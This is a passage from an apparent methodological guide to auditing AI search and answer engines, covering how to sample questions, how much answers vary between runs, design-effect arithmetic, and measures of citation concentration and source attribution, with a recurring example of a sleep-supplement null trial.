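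Questions can also come from online forums. In *The Wisdom of the Loudest*, Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan (2026) studied Reddit Answers, a tool that writes answers from discussions on Reddit. They started with real posts asking for advice, but the tool refused about 75% of them when they were submitted in full. They therefore used a language model to condense 10,000 posts into short queries, removing details such as the writer's age unless the question needed them. The queries still reflect real concerns, but they lose some context that might have changed the answer.

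Auditors can also write the questions themselves or have a model write them. For *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) had ChatGPT generate 200 queries for each of three product topics and kept the duplicates, reasoning that people often ask the questions a model often writes. He acknowledges that the model may associate a topic with particular sources, which could influence the questions it writes.

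For an exposure audit, a sensible compromise is to take a core set of questions from logs and add questions written about the disputed point. The two sets need separate results. If assistants mention the null trial in 10% of answers to 20 logged questions and 60% of answers to 20 written ones, the pooled figure of 35% is too high for typical users and too low for users interested in the dispute. Hu and colleagues' 84% needs similar care because they took roughly equal numbers of most question types to make comparison easier, and parents may ask those types in quite different proportions.

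### Wording and follow-up questions

A person who hopes the supplement works may ask "Is it effective?", while a sceptic may ask "Is it useless?". Hu and colleagues tested the effect of such wording by writing 157 yes-or-no questions in three versions each, such as "Can infants have juice?", "Is it safe for infants to have juice?" and "Is it unsafe for infants to have juice?". Overviews appeared for 86% of the neutral versions, 87% of the "unsafe" ones and 76% of the "safe" ones.

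Hu and colleagues examined 118 questions for which all three versions had produced an Overview, and found no significant link between the tone of the question and the tone of the answer (p = 0.08). Earlier studies, which had not held the topic constant, had reported that AI answers tend to agree with the question's slant. The new result is mildly reassuring, but the test treated the 354 answers as unrelated instead of comparing the three versions of each question, so it may have missed a modest effect. Auditors should still include neutral, hopeful and sceptical versions, and report the mention rate for each.

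Trivial edits to a query can change which sources appear. Grossman and colleagues altered 200 queries with edits such as replacing "what is" with "what's" or adding a question mark. They compared the source lists from the original and edited queries using rank-biased overlap, a score from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to agreement near the top of a list. For Overviews, two runs of an identical query scored 0.69, but the original and edited versions scored 0.49. The score fell from 0.86 to 0.74 for ordinary Google results and hardly changed for Gemini, from 0.52 to 0.50. Answers whose sources differed more also differed more in their text. An auditor who uses one phrasing per question therefore can't tell whether a low mention rate comes from the question itself or from minor details of its wording or punctuation.

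Most audits stop after the first answer, although users often ask more questions. Goodwin (2026), in *Google AI Mode usage jumps 478%, driven by AI Overviews*, reports that the average number of prompts per session in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, more than doubled between January and October 2026. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Scoring With the Engine*, notes that earlier turns in a conversation can materially change the answer. The auditor can write a fixed second question, such as "How strong is the evidence?", and submit it in the same conversation. The audit should report exposure after the first and second answers separately. A follow-up like "Did any trials find no effect?" can test whether the assistant is able to find such a trial, but it also suggests that one exists, so a good result is weak evidence of what users who don't know to ask will see.

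### Country, language, account and device

Chen and Koudas show how easily an auditor can set the wrong location. They submitted 300 commercial questions to ChatGPT and Gemini through their developer interfaces. An application can declare the user's location, and the system can also infer one from the network connection. ChatGPT used the declared city and ignored the network, while Gemini used the network's country and ignored the declared location.

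To separate the effect of location from chance, the researchers ran every question twice in each setting. Their index is the average overlap in cited sites between two identical requests, minus the overlap between requests from different places, so zero means location has no effect. For questions that don't depend on place, such as "best robot vacuum", ChatGPT's index was 0.03 between countries and Gemini's was 0.23. The supplement question doesn't depend on place either. An auditor in Canada who declared a London location would probably get much the same sources as a Londoner from ChatGPT, but sources for Canada from Gemini. The study used small models, and consumer apps may behave differently.

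Location within a country seems to matter less for general questions. Hu and colleagues repeated their searches from five places and found no significant difference. Many large audits use only one place and one date. *Answer Bubbles* (2026), which compared five systems on 11,000 real queries, is one of them and lists this as a limitation.

Language and country need separate tests, because comparing English questions asked from the US with German questions asked from Germany would mix the two effects. *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025) translated 100 English queries into five other languages and compared the sites cited in the answers to each version. *The Language of the Question Selects the Market* (2026) treats language and network location as separate factors. An auditor can do the same by asking each question in both English and German from both a US and a German connection.

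There is little evidence on how account history affects answers. Grossman and colleagues compared results from a signed-in browser with those from SerpApi, a service that retrieves Google's results automatically. The overlap for Overviews was 0.67, the same as between two automatic runs. This suggests that automatic collection represents at least one ordinary user well, but the comparison used only one person's laptop and didn't test a chatbot that remembers previous conversations. The simplest approach is to use a new account with memory switched off for the main audit, then repeat a sample of questions with accounts that have a history.

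The device affected overlap more than the city did. When one run simulated a phone and the other a desktop computer, overlap for Overviews fell from 0.69 to 0.53. Changing the city from Newark to Austin lowered it only to 0.68. Phone users got slightly more sources, an average of 10.4 compared with 9.4 on desktop, although Google shows only three until the reader opens the rest.

### Consumer product or programming interface

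Programming interfaces make it easy to submit thousands of questions, but the answers they return don't always match what users see. Alipour, Kargar and Zihayat (2026), in *When Attention Becomes Exposure in Generative Search*, studied 44 organisations in Web3 (loosely, internet services built on blockchains) that reward people for promoting them on X. The researchers asked three questions about each organisation and checked which promoters the answers cited. In both Grok and Perplexity, the ten most prominent promoters each received a larger share of citations, on average, than those in the bottom half of the rankings, by more than four percentage points.

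The access method mattered at least as much. Through their programming interfaces, GPT-5, Gemini and Perplexity cited no posts from X, even when the researchers explicitly requested them. In Perplexity's consumer interface, 12% of the sources came from X in a basic test, and 34% when the researchers selected X as a source. Alipour and colleagues could not establish why the two interfaces differed. If the specialists who doubt the supplement discuss the null trial mainly on X, an audit through the programming interface could report zero exposure while ordinary Perplexity users see their posts.

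Querying the model behind a product is riskier than using a service such as SerpApi, which retrieves the results page itself. Grossman and colleagues compared the sources for 7,439 queries in ordinary Google results, Overviews and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They used Jaccard similarity, which divides the number of shared sources by the number of distinct sources in both lists. Overviews and ordinary results had an average score of 0.18, about the same as two lists of ten that share three sources (3/17). Gemini and ordinary results scored 0.16, and Overviews and Gemini only 0.11, even though a Gemini model writes the Overviews.

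Chance doesn't explain these differences. On a sample of 100 queries, two identical runs had overlap scores of 0.78 for ordinary results, 0.66 for Overviews and 0.46 for Gemini. Low overlap also occurs between ordinary search engines. On the rank-weighted score, Google's ordinary results had less in common with Bing's than with either AI system's sources. Still, the low overlap means that an auditor can't use Gemini's programming interface to find out what people see in Overviews. Products from different companies may overlap less still. On 15 commercial prompts, Tannenbaum found that 85% of comparisons between ChatGPT, Copilot, Google and Perplexity had no cited page in common.

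If the auditor can afford to run the full set of questions only through the programming interface, they should also submit perhaps 50 of them through the consumer product. If the null trial appears in 12 of those answers but in only 4 of the programming interface's answers to the same questions, the larger dataset can't support a claim about what users see.

### How much answers vary from run to run

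Sielinski submitted his product queries to Gemini, Perplexity and OpenAI's SearchGPT once a day for nine days. For one topic, running gear, he also repeated them every ten minutes for about four hours, too short for many web pages to change. In the daily runs, the typical overlap between the sites cited for the same query was about 0.3 for Gemini, 0.33 to 0.40 for SearchGPT and 0.5 for Perplexity. Gemini almost never cited exactly the same set of sites twice.

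Goyal and colleagues traced this kind of variation to retrieval by running their 10,000 Reddit queries three times. For queries from large communities, 90% of the answers were nearly identical when two runs retrieved the same posts. Near-identical answers were extremely rare when the posts differed. Retrieval was less stable for small communities, where 25% of pairs of runs retrieved identical sources, compared with 42% for large ones. Questions on specialised topics may therefore need more repeats than popular ones, at least on this system.

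Hu and colleagues compared Google's Overviews with featured snippets, which are short extracts from a single website that Google sometimes shows on the same page. Both appeared on 322 pages, and about a third of the pairs were inconsistent. Numbers did not match in 18.7% of all pairs, and 11.8% differed in conditions, severity or certainty. Another 1.8% contradicted each other directly, such as "safe" and "unsafe". The inconsistency rate is sometimes cited as evidence of run-to-run variation, and Sielinski describes it as a 33% inconsistency in whether Overviews appear for a given query. But the study collected each page only once, so it cannot show whether results change when someone searches twice.

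Sielinski used the bootstrap to show the uncertainty in a single day's results. A computer draws answers at random from the sample, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has a new sample of the same size. It recalculates the result, repeats the process 1,000 times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of results. In one sample of 200 SearchGPT answers about running gear, Tom's Guide had 9.5% of citations (interval 5.5% to 12.5%) and Runner's World had 6.0% (4.0% to 8.0%). Two sources can differ even when their intervals overlap, so the auditor should calculate an interval for the difference. Here the difference is 3.5 percentage points with a margin of error of roughly 4, so Tom's Guide may not really be ahead.

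An interval from one day can also be badly wrong about other days. On the first day, National Geographic received 3.2% of Gemini's citations on bird feeders, with an interval from 2.4% to 4.2%, but its average over nine days was 0.5%. Changes to the product can cause larger shifts. Crowe (2026) reports in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates* that ChatGPT's citations of major publishers fell by as much as 90% while their Google rankings held steady.

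It is better to spread runs over several days and record the date and model of each. Tannenbaum found that, on average, 67% of the pages in the combined lists for 5 and 6 June appeared on only one of the two days. The auditor should also check for stored copies. Tannenbaum's results from 4 and 5 June were exact duplicates, possibly because of caching, and were not counted as independent.

### More questions or more runs

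Suppose an auditor collects 400 answers about sleep supplements, and 25% state the dissenting result. If the answers were independent, the 95% margin of error would be:

1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 400) = 4.2 percentage points

But if the 400 answers come from 40 questions with 10 runs each, they are not independent, because the dissenting result appears much more often in answers to some questions than to others. The within-question correlation, ρ, measures this dependence. It is 0 when knowing the outcome of one run doesn't help predict another run of the same question, and 1 when every run of a question has the same outcome. With a 25% mention rate and ρ = 0.5, the result appears in a second run 62.5% of the time if it appeared in the first, and 12.5% if it didn't.

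The design effect shows how much information the repetition costs. For m runs per question, it is:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With ten runs per question and a correlation of 0.5 between them, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 400 answers therefore carry as much information as 400 / 5.5, or about 73, independent ones. For an observed rate of 25%, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 73), or about 10 points, instead of the 4 points that 400 independent answers would give. The auditor can say only that the true rate is probably between 15% and 35%.

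The same number of answers goes much further with more questions:

| Questions × runs | Design effect | Equivalent independent answers | Margin around 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 × 10 | 5.5 | 73 | 10 points |
| 100 × 4 | 2.5 | 160 | 6.7 points |
| 200 × 2 | 1.5 | 267 | 5.2 points |
| 400 × 1 | 1.0 | 400 | 4.2 points |

Extra runs can't make up for a shortage of questions. With 40 questions and ρ = 0.5, the margin would stay above 9 points even after a thousand runs of each. Running 400 questions once gives the smallest margin, but then there is no way to estimate ρ or to tell an unstable system from a stable one. Two runs per question are usually a good compromise.

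Two runs are also enough to estimate ρ. If D is the share of questions whose two runs disagree and p is the overall mention rate, then ρ is approximately 1 − D / [2p(1 − p)]. With 200 questions and a mention rate of 25%, about 37 disagreements would give a correlation of 0.5. A pilot with 50 questions can give a rough estimate of ρ for planning. The auditor should fix the sample size before the main collection. Sielinski found that SearchGPT's intervals sometimes narrowed and then widened as he added queries, so an auditor who stopped at the first narrow interval would overstate the precision.

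These calculations assume that the questions are independent. If the 200 questions are 40 questions phrased five ways each, the auditor should treat each group of five as one question with ten runs, which brings the margin back towards 10 points.

Many runs are worthwhile when the claim is about one important question. If ten runs of "Does this supplement help older people sleep?" never mention the null trial, the true mention rate could still be as high as 26%, because at that rate all ten runs would omit the trial about 5% of the time. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 5%, the auditor would need 59 runs without a mention.

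## Counting cited sources and measuring their concentration

Most published audits of answer engines count links, which are the easiest part of an answer to count. The counts show which websites a system relies on and how heavily, but not whether an answer about the sleep supplement mentions the trial that found no effect. Researchers and journalists still use the counts as evidence of how diverse AI answers are, so an auditor needs to know what each figure means and why two figures may conflict.

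The auditor first has to define a citation. If an answer links to the same page after three different sentences, that could count as one citation or three. Raw data also needs cleaning. For *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026) submitted 614 questions three times each to the web and app versions of four platforms. They kept 160,860 of the 214,119 raw records their software collected, discarding about a quarter.

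"Source" also needs a definition, since it can mean a page, a host such as en.wikipedia.org, a whole domain such as wikipedia.org, or the company that owns several domains. Sometimes the choice has little effect on measured concentration. *Cited Web Sources in LLM Answers about Brands* (2026), a multilingual audit with 131,514 citations, found that 80% of citations went to 18.4% of domains, or to 21.0% of hosts. The choice has a much larger effect for the Chinese platforms discussed below.

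### Five measures and one example

*Top-k share* is the share of citations that goes to the k most-cited sites. It does not measure how the remaining citations are divided among the other sites.

The *Gini coefficient* shows how unequally the citations are spread over the sites that received any. It takes the average difference in citations between all pairs of sites and divides it by twice the average number of citations per site:

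G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²x̄)

Here xᵢ is the number of citations to site i, n is the number of sites and x̄ is the average number of citations per site. The result is 0 if every site has the same number and approaches 1 if one site among many has nearly all the citations.

The *Herfindahl–Hirschman index* (HHI), which competition regulators use to judge mergers, is the sum of the squares of each site's share of the citations. It equals the chance that two citations drawn at random, with replacement, lead to the same site. Regulators usually express shares as percentages, so their scale runs to 10,000 and an HHI of 0.32 becomes 3,200.

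The *effective number of sources* is 1 divided by HHI. It is the number of equally cited sites that would produce the same HHI, which makes it the easiest of these figures to explain.

*Jaccard overlap*, the Jaccard similarity described earlier (shared sites divided by distinct sites), measures whether two systems or two runs cite the same sites. It does not account for how often they cite each one.

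Suppose an assistant's answers cite five sites 50, 20, 10, 10 and 10 times. The average difference between pairs is 14.4 citations and the average site has 20, so the Gini coefficient is 14.4 / 40 = 0.36. HHI is 0.25 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.32. The assistant then cites five more sites, once each:

| Measure | Five sites | Ten sites | Suggests that concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 share | 50% | 48% | fell slightly |
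| Top-3 share | 80% | 76% | fell slightly |
| Gini coefficient | 0.36 | 0.62 | rose sharply |
| HHI | 0.32 | 0.29 | fell slightly |
| Effective number of sources | 3.1 | 3.4 | fell slightly |

The five added sites hold 5 of the 105 citations, so a randomly chosen citation still leads to one of the original sites 95% of the time, and HHI and the top shares barely change. The Gini coefficient rises sharply because it compares every site with every other, and half of the sites now have one citation each while the most-cited site has 50. It measures whether the cited sites get similar amounts of attention, which probably matters more to publishers than to readers.

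The Gini coefficient also doesn't reflect how few sites there are. An assistant that split all its citations equally between two sites would score 0, which means perfect equality. For questions about readers, an auditor should normally report the effective number of sites and a top-k share, along with the plain count of sites.

A count alone can mislead. Carragher (2026), in *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited*, assembled ownership records for 9,761 news sites and measured how concentrated their traffic is in 77 countries. The UK has 215 identified owners and Türkiye has 26, but UK traffic is more concentrated because the BBC alone holds 40% of it. The UK's HHI is 1,877, or about 5.3 effective owners, while Türkiye's is 1,360, or about 7.4.

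### What the large audits found

The example's disagreement between measures occurs in real data. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, analysed 366,087 citations from the AI Search Arena, a website where people compare two AI answers to the same question. The answers came from 12 models by OpenAI, Google and Perplexity between March and May 2025. About 9% of the citations went to news outlets:

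| Provider | News outlets cited | Top-20 share | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 707 | 67.3% | 0.83 |
| Google | 881 | 31.9% | 0.69 |
| Perplexity | 1,430 | 28.5% | 0.77 |

Perplexity's models had the least concentrated citations of the three by top-20 share, but Google's did by the Gini coefficient. Yang explains that Perplexity cited many more outlets only once or twice, which raised its Gini coefficient, as the five newcomers did in the example.

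The published shares also allow a rough estimate of HHI. Reuters received 22.8% of the OpenAI models' news citations and the Associated Press 12.2%, and the top 20 outlets' shares imply an HHI of about 0.08. That is equivalent to about 12 equally cited outlets, although the models cited 707. The same calculation gives the equivalent of at least 80 equally cited outlets for Google and for Perplexity, but it can't show which of the two was more concentrated because too much depends on the outlets outside the top 20. These models are well over a year old, so the ranking may have changed.

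Answers to health and politics questions also cite a few domains often and many rarely. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos submitted 712 questions on politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The answers cited 26,266 different pages on 7,675 domains. The 25 most-cited domains received 23.8% of the citations, while 59.1% of all the domains received only one citation each. Within the top 25, government websites accounted for a third of the citations and Wikipedia for 15%, while news outlets barely appeared.

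Gini coefficients from different audits can't be compared directly. *Don't Measure Once* (2026), which tracked answers about consumer brands from January to March 2026, reports another set. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) also report Gini coefficients in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, for which they submitted 55,936 queries to six AI engines and to Google and Bing.

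| Audit | Material | ChatGPT or OpenAI models | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Synthetic Sources?* | 712 questions, all sites | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| *Don't Measure Once* | Brand questions, all sites | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Yang | 24,069 conversations, news outlets only | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 55,936 queries, all sites | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Perplexity's citations almost certainly did not become steadily more concentrated from row to row, since the rows differ in topic, model and sample size. Sample size alone can change the Gini coefficient. If a system cites Wikipedia and one site it hasn't cited before in every answer, its Gini coefficient is 0.41 after 10 answers and 0.50 after 1,000. Its HHI changes less and in the opposite direction, from 0.275 to 0.25. To compare two systems fairly, an auditor can draw the same number of citations at random from each many times, calculate the measure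 for each draw, and average the results.

Sample size also matters for Zhang and colleagues' main result. They found Gini coefficients between 0.76 and 0.86 for the six AI engines, slightly lower than Google's 0.87 and Bing's 0.89, and concluded that AI engines spread their citations a little more evenly. But the AI engines cited an average of 4.3 pages per answer, compared with 10.3 on a page of search results, and smaller samples tend to produce lower Gini coefficients. Among the AI engines, Copilot made the most citations and had the highest coefficient, while Grok made the fewest and had the lowest. Zhang and colleagues themselves suggest that low citation counts may explain part of the result for Grok and Gemini.

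Their figures also cover only answers that contain links. Grok cited nothing in 82% of its answers and Gemini cited nothing in 38%, so Grok's 0.76 describes fewer than one answer in five. An auditor should publish the share of answers without citations next to any measure of concentration.

### Why an engine can cite more sites and still favour a few

In the same data, 37% of all domains appeared only in AI answers, 38% appeared in both AI answers and search results, and the remaining 25% appeared only in search results. This seemingly much wider range of sources need not conflict with the heavy concentration that Yang describes, because the two findings count different things.

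The 37% is a share of domains, so a site with one citation counts as much as Wikipedia. A share of citations would be quite different. In *Synthetic Sources?*, domains with only one citation made up 59.1% of domains but received about 17% of citations, fewer than the top 25 domains received. Zhang and colleagues also compare six AI engines with the first pages of two search engines. Six systems that select sources differently will probably turn up more sites than two, even if each relies on a narrow selection.

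The number of citations per answer also affects measured concentration. Suppose a system cites Wikipedia in every answer, and the auditor counts each site once per answer. If answers cite an average of 3.4 sites, as the AI engines did, Wikipedia gets 29% of all citations. If they cite 7.3, the average for search results, it gets 14%. Shorter lists therefore make AI answers look more concentrated by HHI and top shares, whereas their smaller number of citations makes them look less concentrated by the Gini coefficient.

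This ceiling can also be used to check published figures. In *Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, Li, Guan and colleagues (2026) collected 410 AI overviews from Baidu, China's largest search engine, with 6,154 references. They report that one host had 27.1% of the references and that they counted each host only once per overview. These statements can't both be true, because a host counted once in each of the 410 overviews would have only 6.7% of the references. The 27.1% probably includes repeated links to the same host within an overview.

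#### Pooled figures and single readers

A figure that combines several systems can hide what each system's users see. *AI's got news for you*, by Roa Powell and Carsten Jung of the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's AI Overviews with 100 invented news questions. On average, a single brand received 34% of each tool's news citations, but the brand differed between tools. According to IPPR's *Revealed*, the Guardian appeared in 58% of ChatGPT's answers, while the BBC appeared in none of ChatGPT's or Gemini's. The BBC was the leading source on AI Overviews.

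Suppose one assistant gives half its links to the Guardian, another gives half to the BBC, and both spread the rest over hundreds of sites. Each has an HHI of about 0.25. If both make the same number of citations, pooling them gives each outlet 25% of the total and lowers HHI to about 0.125, although neither assistant's answers have changed. Carragher points out that pooling always lowers HHI, and therefore calculates it for each system before averaging. Pooling can raise the Gini coefficient, however. In *Synthetic Sources?* it was between 0.49 and 0.65 for the individual engines but 0.68 for all four together, probably because the engines share popular sites such as Wikipedia while each adds its own set of rarely cited sites.

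Pooling questions causes the same problem. If an assistant answers 100 questions using a single, different site for each, the pooled effective number of sources is 100, even though the reader of each answer sees only one.

Data on the links people follow suggests that an assistant can send different households to different websites without sending each household to a wider range. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) compares the websites that households reached from ChatGPT and from Google. Across all households, ChatGPT's traffic was much less concentrated, with an HHI of 0.0055 compared with 0.0191 for Google (after a small correction for the number of sites). This advantage disappeared within a single household's week, where the average HHI was 0.069 for ChatGPT and 0.072 for Google in one comparison, and 0.130 and 0.077 in another. Only a minority of readers click on links,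 so an auditor should do the equivalent calculation for citations, finding the effective number of sources for each question and then averaging.

The BBC's share in the British study also depends on whether the auditor counts links or answers. According to Press Gazette, the BBC received 41% of the news links in AI Overviews and 31% of those in Perplexity. City AM's *BBC left out of ChatGPT AI news sources* reports that the BBC was cited in 52.5% and 36% of answers, respectively. The share of answers is closer to what a reader experiences, but auditors can't use it to calculate HHI because one answer can cite several brands, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

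#### Sites with the same owner

Separate sites may belong to one company. If three sites each receive 20% of citations, they add 0.12 to the HHI when counted separately but 0.36 when counted as one owner.

In the Baidu overviews that Li and colleagues collected, the leading hosts were Baidu's encyclopedia, its publishing platform and its question-and-answer service. Even though the study counted these as three sources, the Gini coefficient was 0.895, compared with 0.500 for Google's overviews on the same Chinese questions. The repeated links may have inflated Baidu's figure, but the gap is so wide that it would probably remain after a recount. Grouping the hosts by owner would raise Baidu's top share further.

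Other Chinese assistants also favour their own companies' sites. According to *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (2026), Baidu-owned domains received 24.4% of the citations from Baidu's assistant Wenxin, and ByteDance-owned domains received 25.9% of those from ByteDance's Doubao. Both rates were more than 13 times the study's baseline. Concentration varied widely between platforms. The top 20 domains received 70.8% of Wenxin's citations but only 20.5% of DeepSeek's.

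In the news data, grouping sites by owner raised the HHI of traffic by a median factor of 1.3. Carragher compared traffic with citations by five AI systems. In the median country, citations were 1.23 (Grok) to 2.08 (Gemini) times as concentrated as traffic when measured by outlet, and 1.11 to 1.79 times when measured by owner. Ownership therefore accounts for only part of the gap. The owner figures cover only 54 countries, and just 1,653 of the 4,584 cited news sites have a known owner. Carragher accepts that some extra concentration may be unavoidable because AI systems cite few sources per answer.

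AI citations can be more concentrated than news traffic and slightly more evenly spread across sources than search results. The two comparisons use different baselines and different measures.

### Ordinary search as a baseline for sources

For most auditors, ordinary search is the more useful baseline, because it shows what the same person might have found without the AI answer. In *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI*, Kirsten, Große Perdekamp and colleagues (2026) submitted 4,706 queries to Google's ordinary search and five generative systems in September 2025. The queries covered politics, science, shopping, current trends and general questions. On average, 53% of the domains in an AI Overview were missing from Google's top ten results for the same query, and 27% were missing from the top 100.

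Findings for health questions are similar. *Information diversity and authority shifts in Google's AI overviews* (Sünkler, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to collect results for 900 health queries in the US. AI answers appeared for 87.7% of the queries, and their sources overlapped with the ordinary results by 46.2%. The ordinary results favoured clinical authorities, whereas YouTube was the second-most-cited source in the AI answers.

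Percentages like these depend on the denominator. If two lists of ten sites have three sites in common, their overlap is 30% when the auditor divides by ten. Their Jaccard overlap is 18%, because it divides by the 17 distinct sites across both lists. Comparing one audit's percentage with another's Jaccard score would suggest a difference that doesn't exist.

The overlap between an AI system's sources and search results also needs comparing with the overlap between the AI system's own sources when a query is repeated. When Kirsten and colleagues repeated their queries after about two months, the Jaccard overlap between the two sets of links was 45% for ordinary search and 18% for AI Overviews. An Overview whose sources change that much can't overlap heavily with any fixed list. Grossman and colleagues also found generative search less stable than ordinary search when they repeated queries,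 so part of the difference between AI and search sources comes from variation between runs.

Jaccard overlap behaves badly when the lists differ in length. Li and colleagues took 500 English queries from Bing, translated them into Chinese and compared the hosts in the resulting overviews:

| Pair | Shared hosts | Jaccard overlap | Share of the shorter list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Chinese and Google English | 179 | 0.034 | 6.7% |
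| Baidu Chinese and Google Chinese | 103 | 0.032 | 23% |
| Baidu Chinese and Google English | 25 | 0.008 | 5.6% |

The first two pairs look equally dissimilar by Jaccard overlap. But Baidu's overviews cited only 443 hosts, while Google's Chinese overviews cited 2,843, so their Jaccard overlap couldn't have exceeded 0.16 even if Google had cited every host that Baidu did. Nearly a quarter of Baidu's hosts also appeared in Google's Chinese overviews (last column). That share tends to be higher when one list is short. An auditor should therefore publish the number of shared hosts and the length of both lists, so that readers can calculate either measure.

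Jaccard overlap gives a site with one citation the same weight as the most-cited site, so the long tail also lowers it. In *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Google's AI search and Grok shared eight of their ten most-cited domains, an overlap of 0.67. Two systems can therefore cite nearly the same leading sites even if their complete lists of cited sites have little in common.

To compare an assistant fairly with a search engine, the auditor should ask both the same questions on the same day and cut both lists of sources to the same length. If the assistant cites four sites, the auditor should compare them with the first four search results, since many people look no further. Comparing them with all ten results is also useful, because a reader who scrolls can see them.

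Comparisons with older data need more caution. Nielsen (2026), in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated*, used the shares of the top ten brands in the British study to calculate an HHI for each AI tool. He compared the results with 2017 UK figures for news reached directly or through search, social media and news aggregators. All four AI tools were far more concentrated than any of those routes. The BBC's 41% share of links in AI Overviews alone adds 1,681 points to that tool's HHI, close to the 2,000 that Nielsen uses as the threshold for a highly concentrated market.

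Nielsen acknowledges that the figures are not directly comparable. Most of the 2017 figures come from tracking what people did, and the AI figures come from 100 invented questions. Real users also look up football scores and local news, so if the invented questions leaned towards national politics, they would favour large national brands. The result justifies collecting ordinary search results for the same 100 questions, which would show how much of the concentration comes from the AI tools. The result can't show why particular brands lead, though Nielsen notes that some of them have commercial deals with AI companies.

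### Why a source is not a view

Suppose two assistants each answer the supplement question ten times and cite one source per answer. The first cites ten different health websites that all rely on the same favourable review. The second always cites ScienceDirect, a platform that hosts thousands of journals, with five citations leading to a favourable trial and five to the null trial.

| | First assistant | Second assistant |
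|---|---|---|
| Effective number of sites | 10 | 1 |
| Effective number of views in the cited pages | 1 | 2 |

Every measure based on sites gives the first assistant a better score, even though its sources contain only one view. The second cited both sides of the dispute, but its sources look as concentrated as possible. A YouTube citation in the health audit is ambiguous in the same way, since it could be a lecture by the null trial's lead author or an advertisement by a supplement company.

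Different sites can share one editorial line, as government-controlled media do. Across 16 countries, Carragher compared citations to a country's own outlets for questions in the national language and in English. State-controlled outlets received 16.7% of those citations for questions in the national language and 6.0% for questions in English, and Russia and China accounted for most of the difference. If an assistant cited ten Russian state outlets equally, the effective number would be ten by site but one by owner, because Carragher treats all of a country's state-controlled outlets as having one owner. But ownership is a poor guide to scientific views, because a journal publisher does not decide what its authors conclude.

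Kirsten and colleagues also found direct evidence that different sources don't necessarily bring different content. They used a language model to list the concepts that came up in the results for each query, then checked what share of them each system covered. Ordinary search covered 78% on average and the generative systems 71% to 78%. AI Overviews drew half their domains from outside the top ten, but these sources did not widen the range of topics. The first five search results were usually enough for high coverage.

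Li and colleagues found something similar between platforms. For 331 questions that produced an overview in all three settings, the median similarity in meaning between answers from Baidu and Google in Chinese was 0.81 on a scale where 1 is the maximum, even though the two had only 103 hosts in common. The answers may still have disagreed, because the software read only the beginning of longer answers, and opposite conclusions about the same subject can score as similar. A list of concepts has the same weakness.

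A smaller experiment by Kirsten and colleagues comes closer to measuring views. They used questions that can only be answered yes, no or mixed, and had a language model label each response. Of the AI answers, 55% were yes, 19% were no and 26% were mixed. They also labelled each of the top ten search results separately, and all ten had the same label for only 16% of questions. A reader of ordinary search would usually have seen some sign of disagreement on the first page, while about three-quarters of AI answers were a yes or a no.

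The comparison is somewhat unfair to the AI systems because ten separate results have ten chances to differ, while one answer gets only one label. An answer labelled "yes" may still mention a study that found the opposite, and some of the disagreement among search results may come from pages based on a misreading of the question. The comparison is still better evidence about lost dissent than any count of domains, because the researchers examined the content.

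A concentration measure can get worse when a dissenting view is cited more often. Suppose 100 answers about the supplement contain 500 citations, 5 of them to the journal that published the null trial. A month later the journal has 25, with the extra 20 replacing citations to 20 websites that had one each. If HHI was 0.100 before, it is now about 0.102, so citations are slightly more concentrated. But the journal's share has risen from 1% to 5%, and up to 25 answers now link to it, compared with at most 5 before.

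An auditor who wants to track the null trial should therefore count the answers that cite that specific trial and keep this count separate from the concentration measures. The count covers only links, though, and *Answer Bubbles* found that answers don't draw equally on all the sources they cite.

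## Measuring how much a source contributes to the answer

A link to the null trial under an answer shows that the assistant pointed the reader to the trial, but not whether the trial affected the text of the answer. To find out, an auditor has to compare the answer with its source pages, and the company that runs the system decides how many of those pages outsiders can identify.

### What an outsider can observe

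Strauss, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results*, compared the pages that AI systems visited with the pages they cited. They used 13,929 answers from 11 models, along with logs of the pages each model had visited. LMArena, a website for comparing AI models, collected the answers through programming interfaces in March and April 2025.

| Model family | Median pages in the log | Median pages cited | Answers with no citation |
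|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-4o | 2 | 2 | 25% |
| Google Gemini | 4 | 0 | 92% |
| Perplexity Sonar | 10 | 5 | 11% |

GPT-4o's logs show no gap between pages visited and pages cited, but Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trimmed the logs. About 7% of the links in GPT-4o's answers were missing from the logs, and in limited tests OpenAI's consumer interface showed far more visits. Recordings of ChatGPT's data stream, described earlier, support the suspicion, because the newer GPT-5.5 Instant retrieved far more pages than it cited. GPT-4o may therefore show no gap only because its logs leave out the uncited pages.

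A large gap is also ambiguous. The study assumes that the company has already removed irrelevant pages from its logs, so it counts every logged page as relevant. If Sonar opened ten pages and five were useless, those five did not need citations.

An outsider can always see the question, the answer and the links, and sometimes the searches and the list of retrieved pages, but not which passages the software gave to the model or which of them influenced the text. Strauss and colleagues want companies to publish a record for each answer, with a fixed identifier and a relevance score for every retrieved page. Such a record would show whether the system found the null trial and ranked it low, but not whether the model used it. Researchers who want to study directly how a model uses sources usually build their own RAG systems, where they control what the model receives.

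### Exposure to the model

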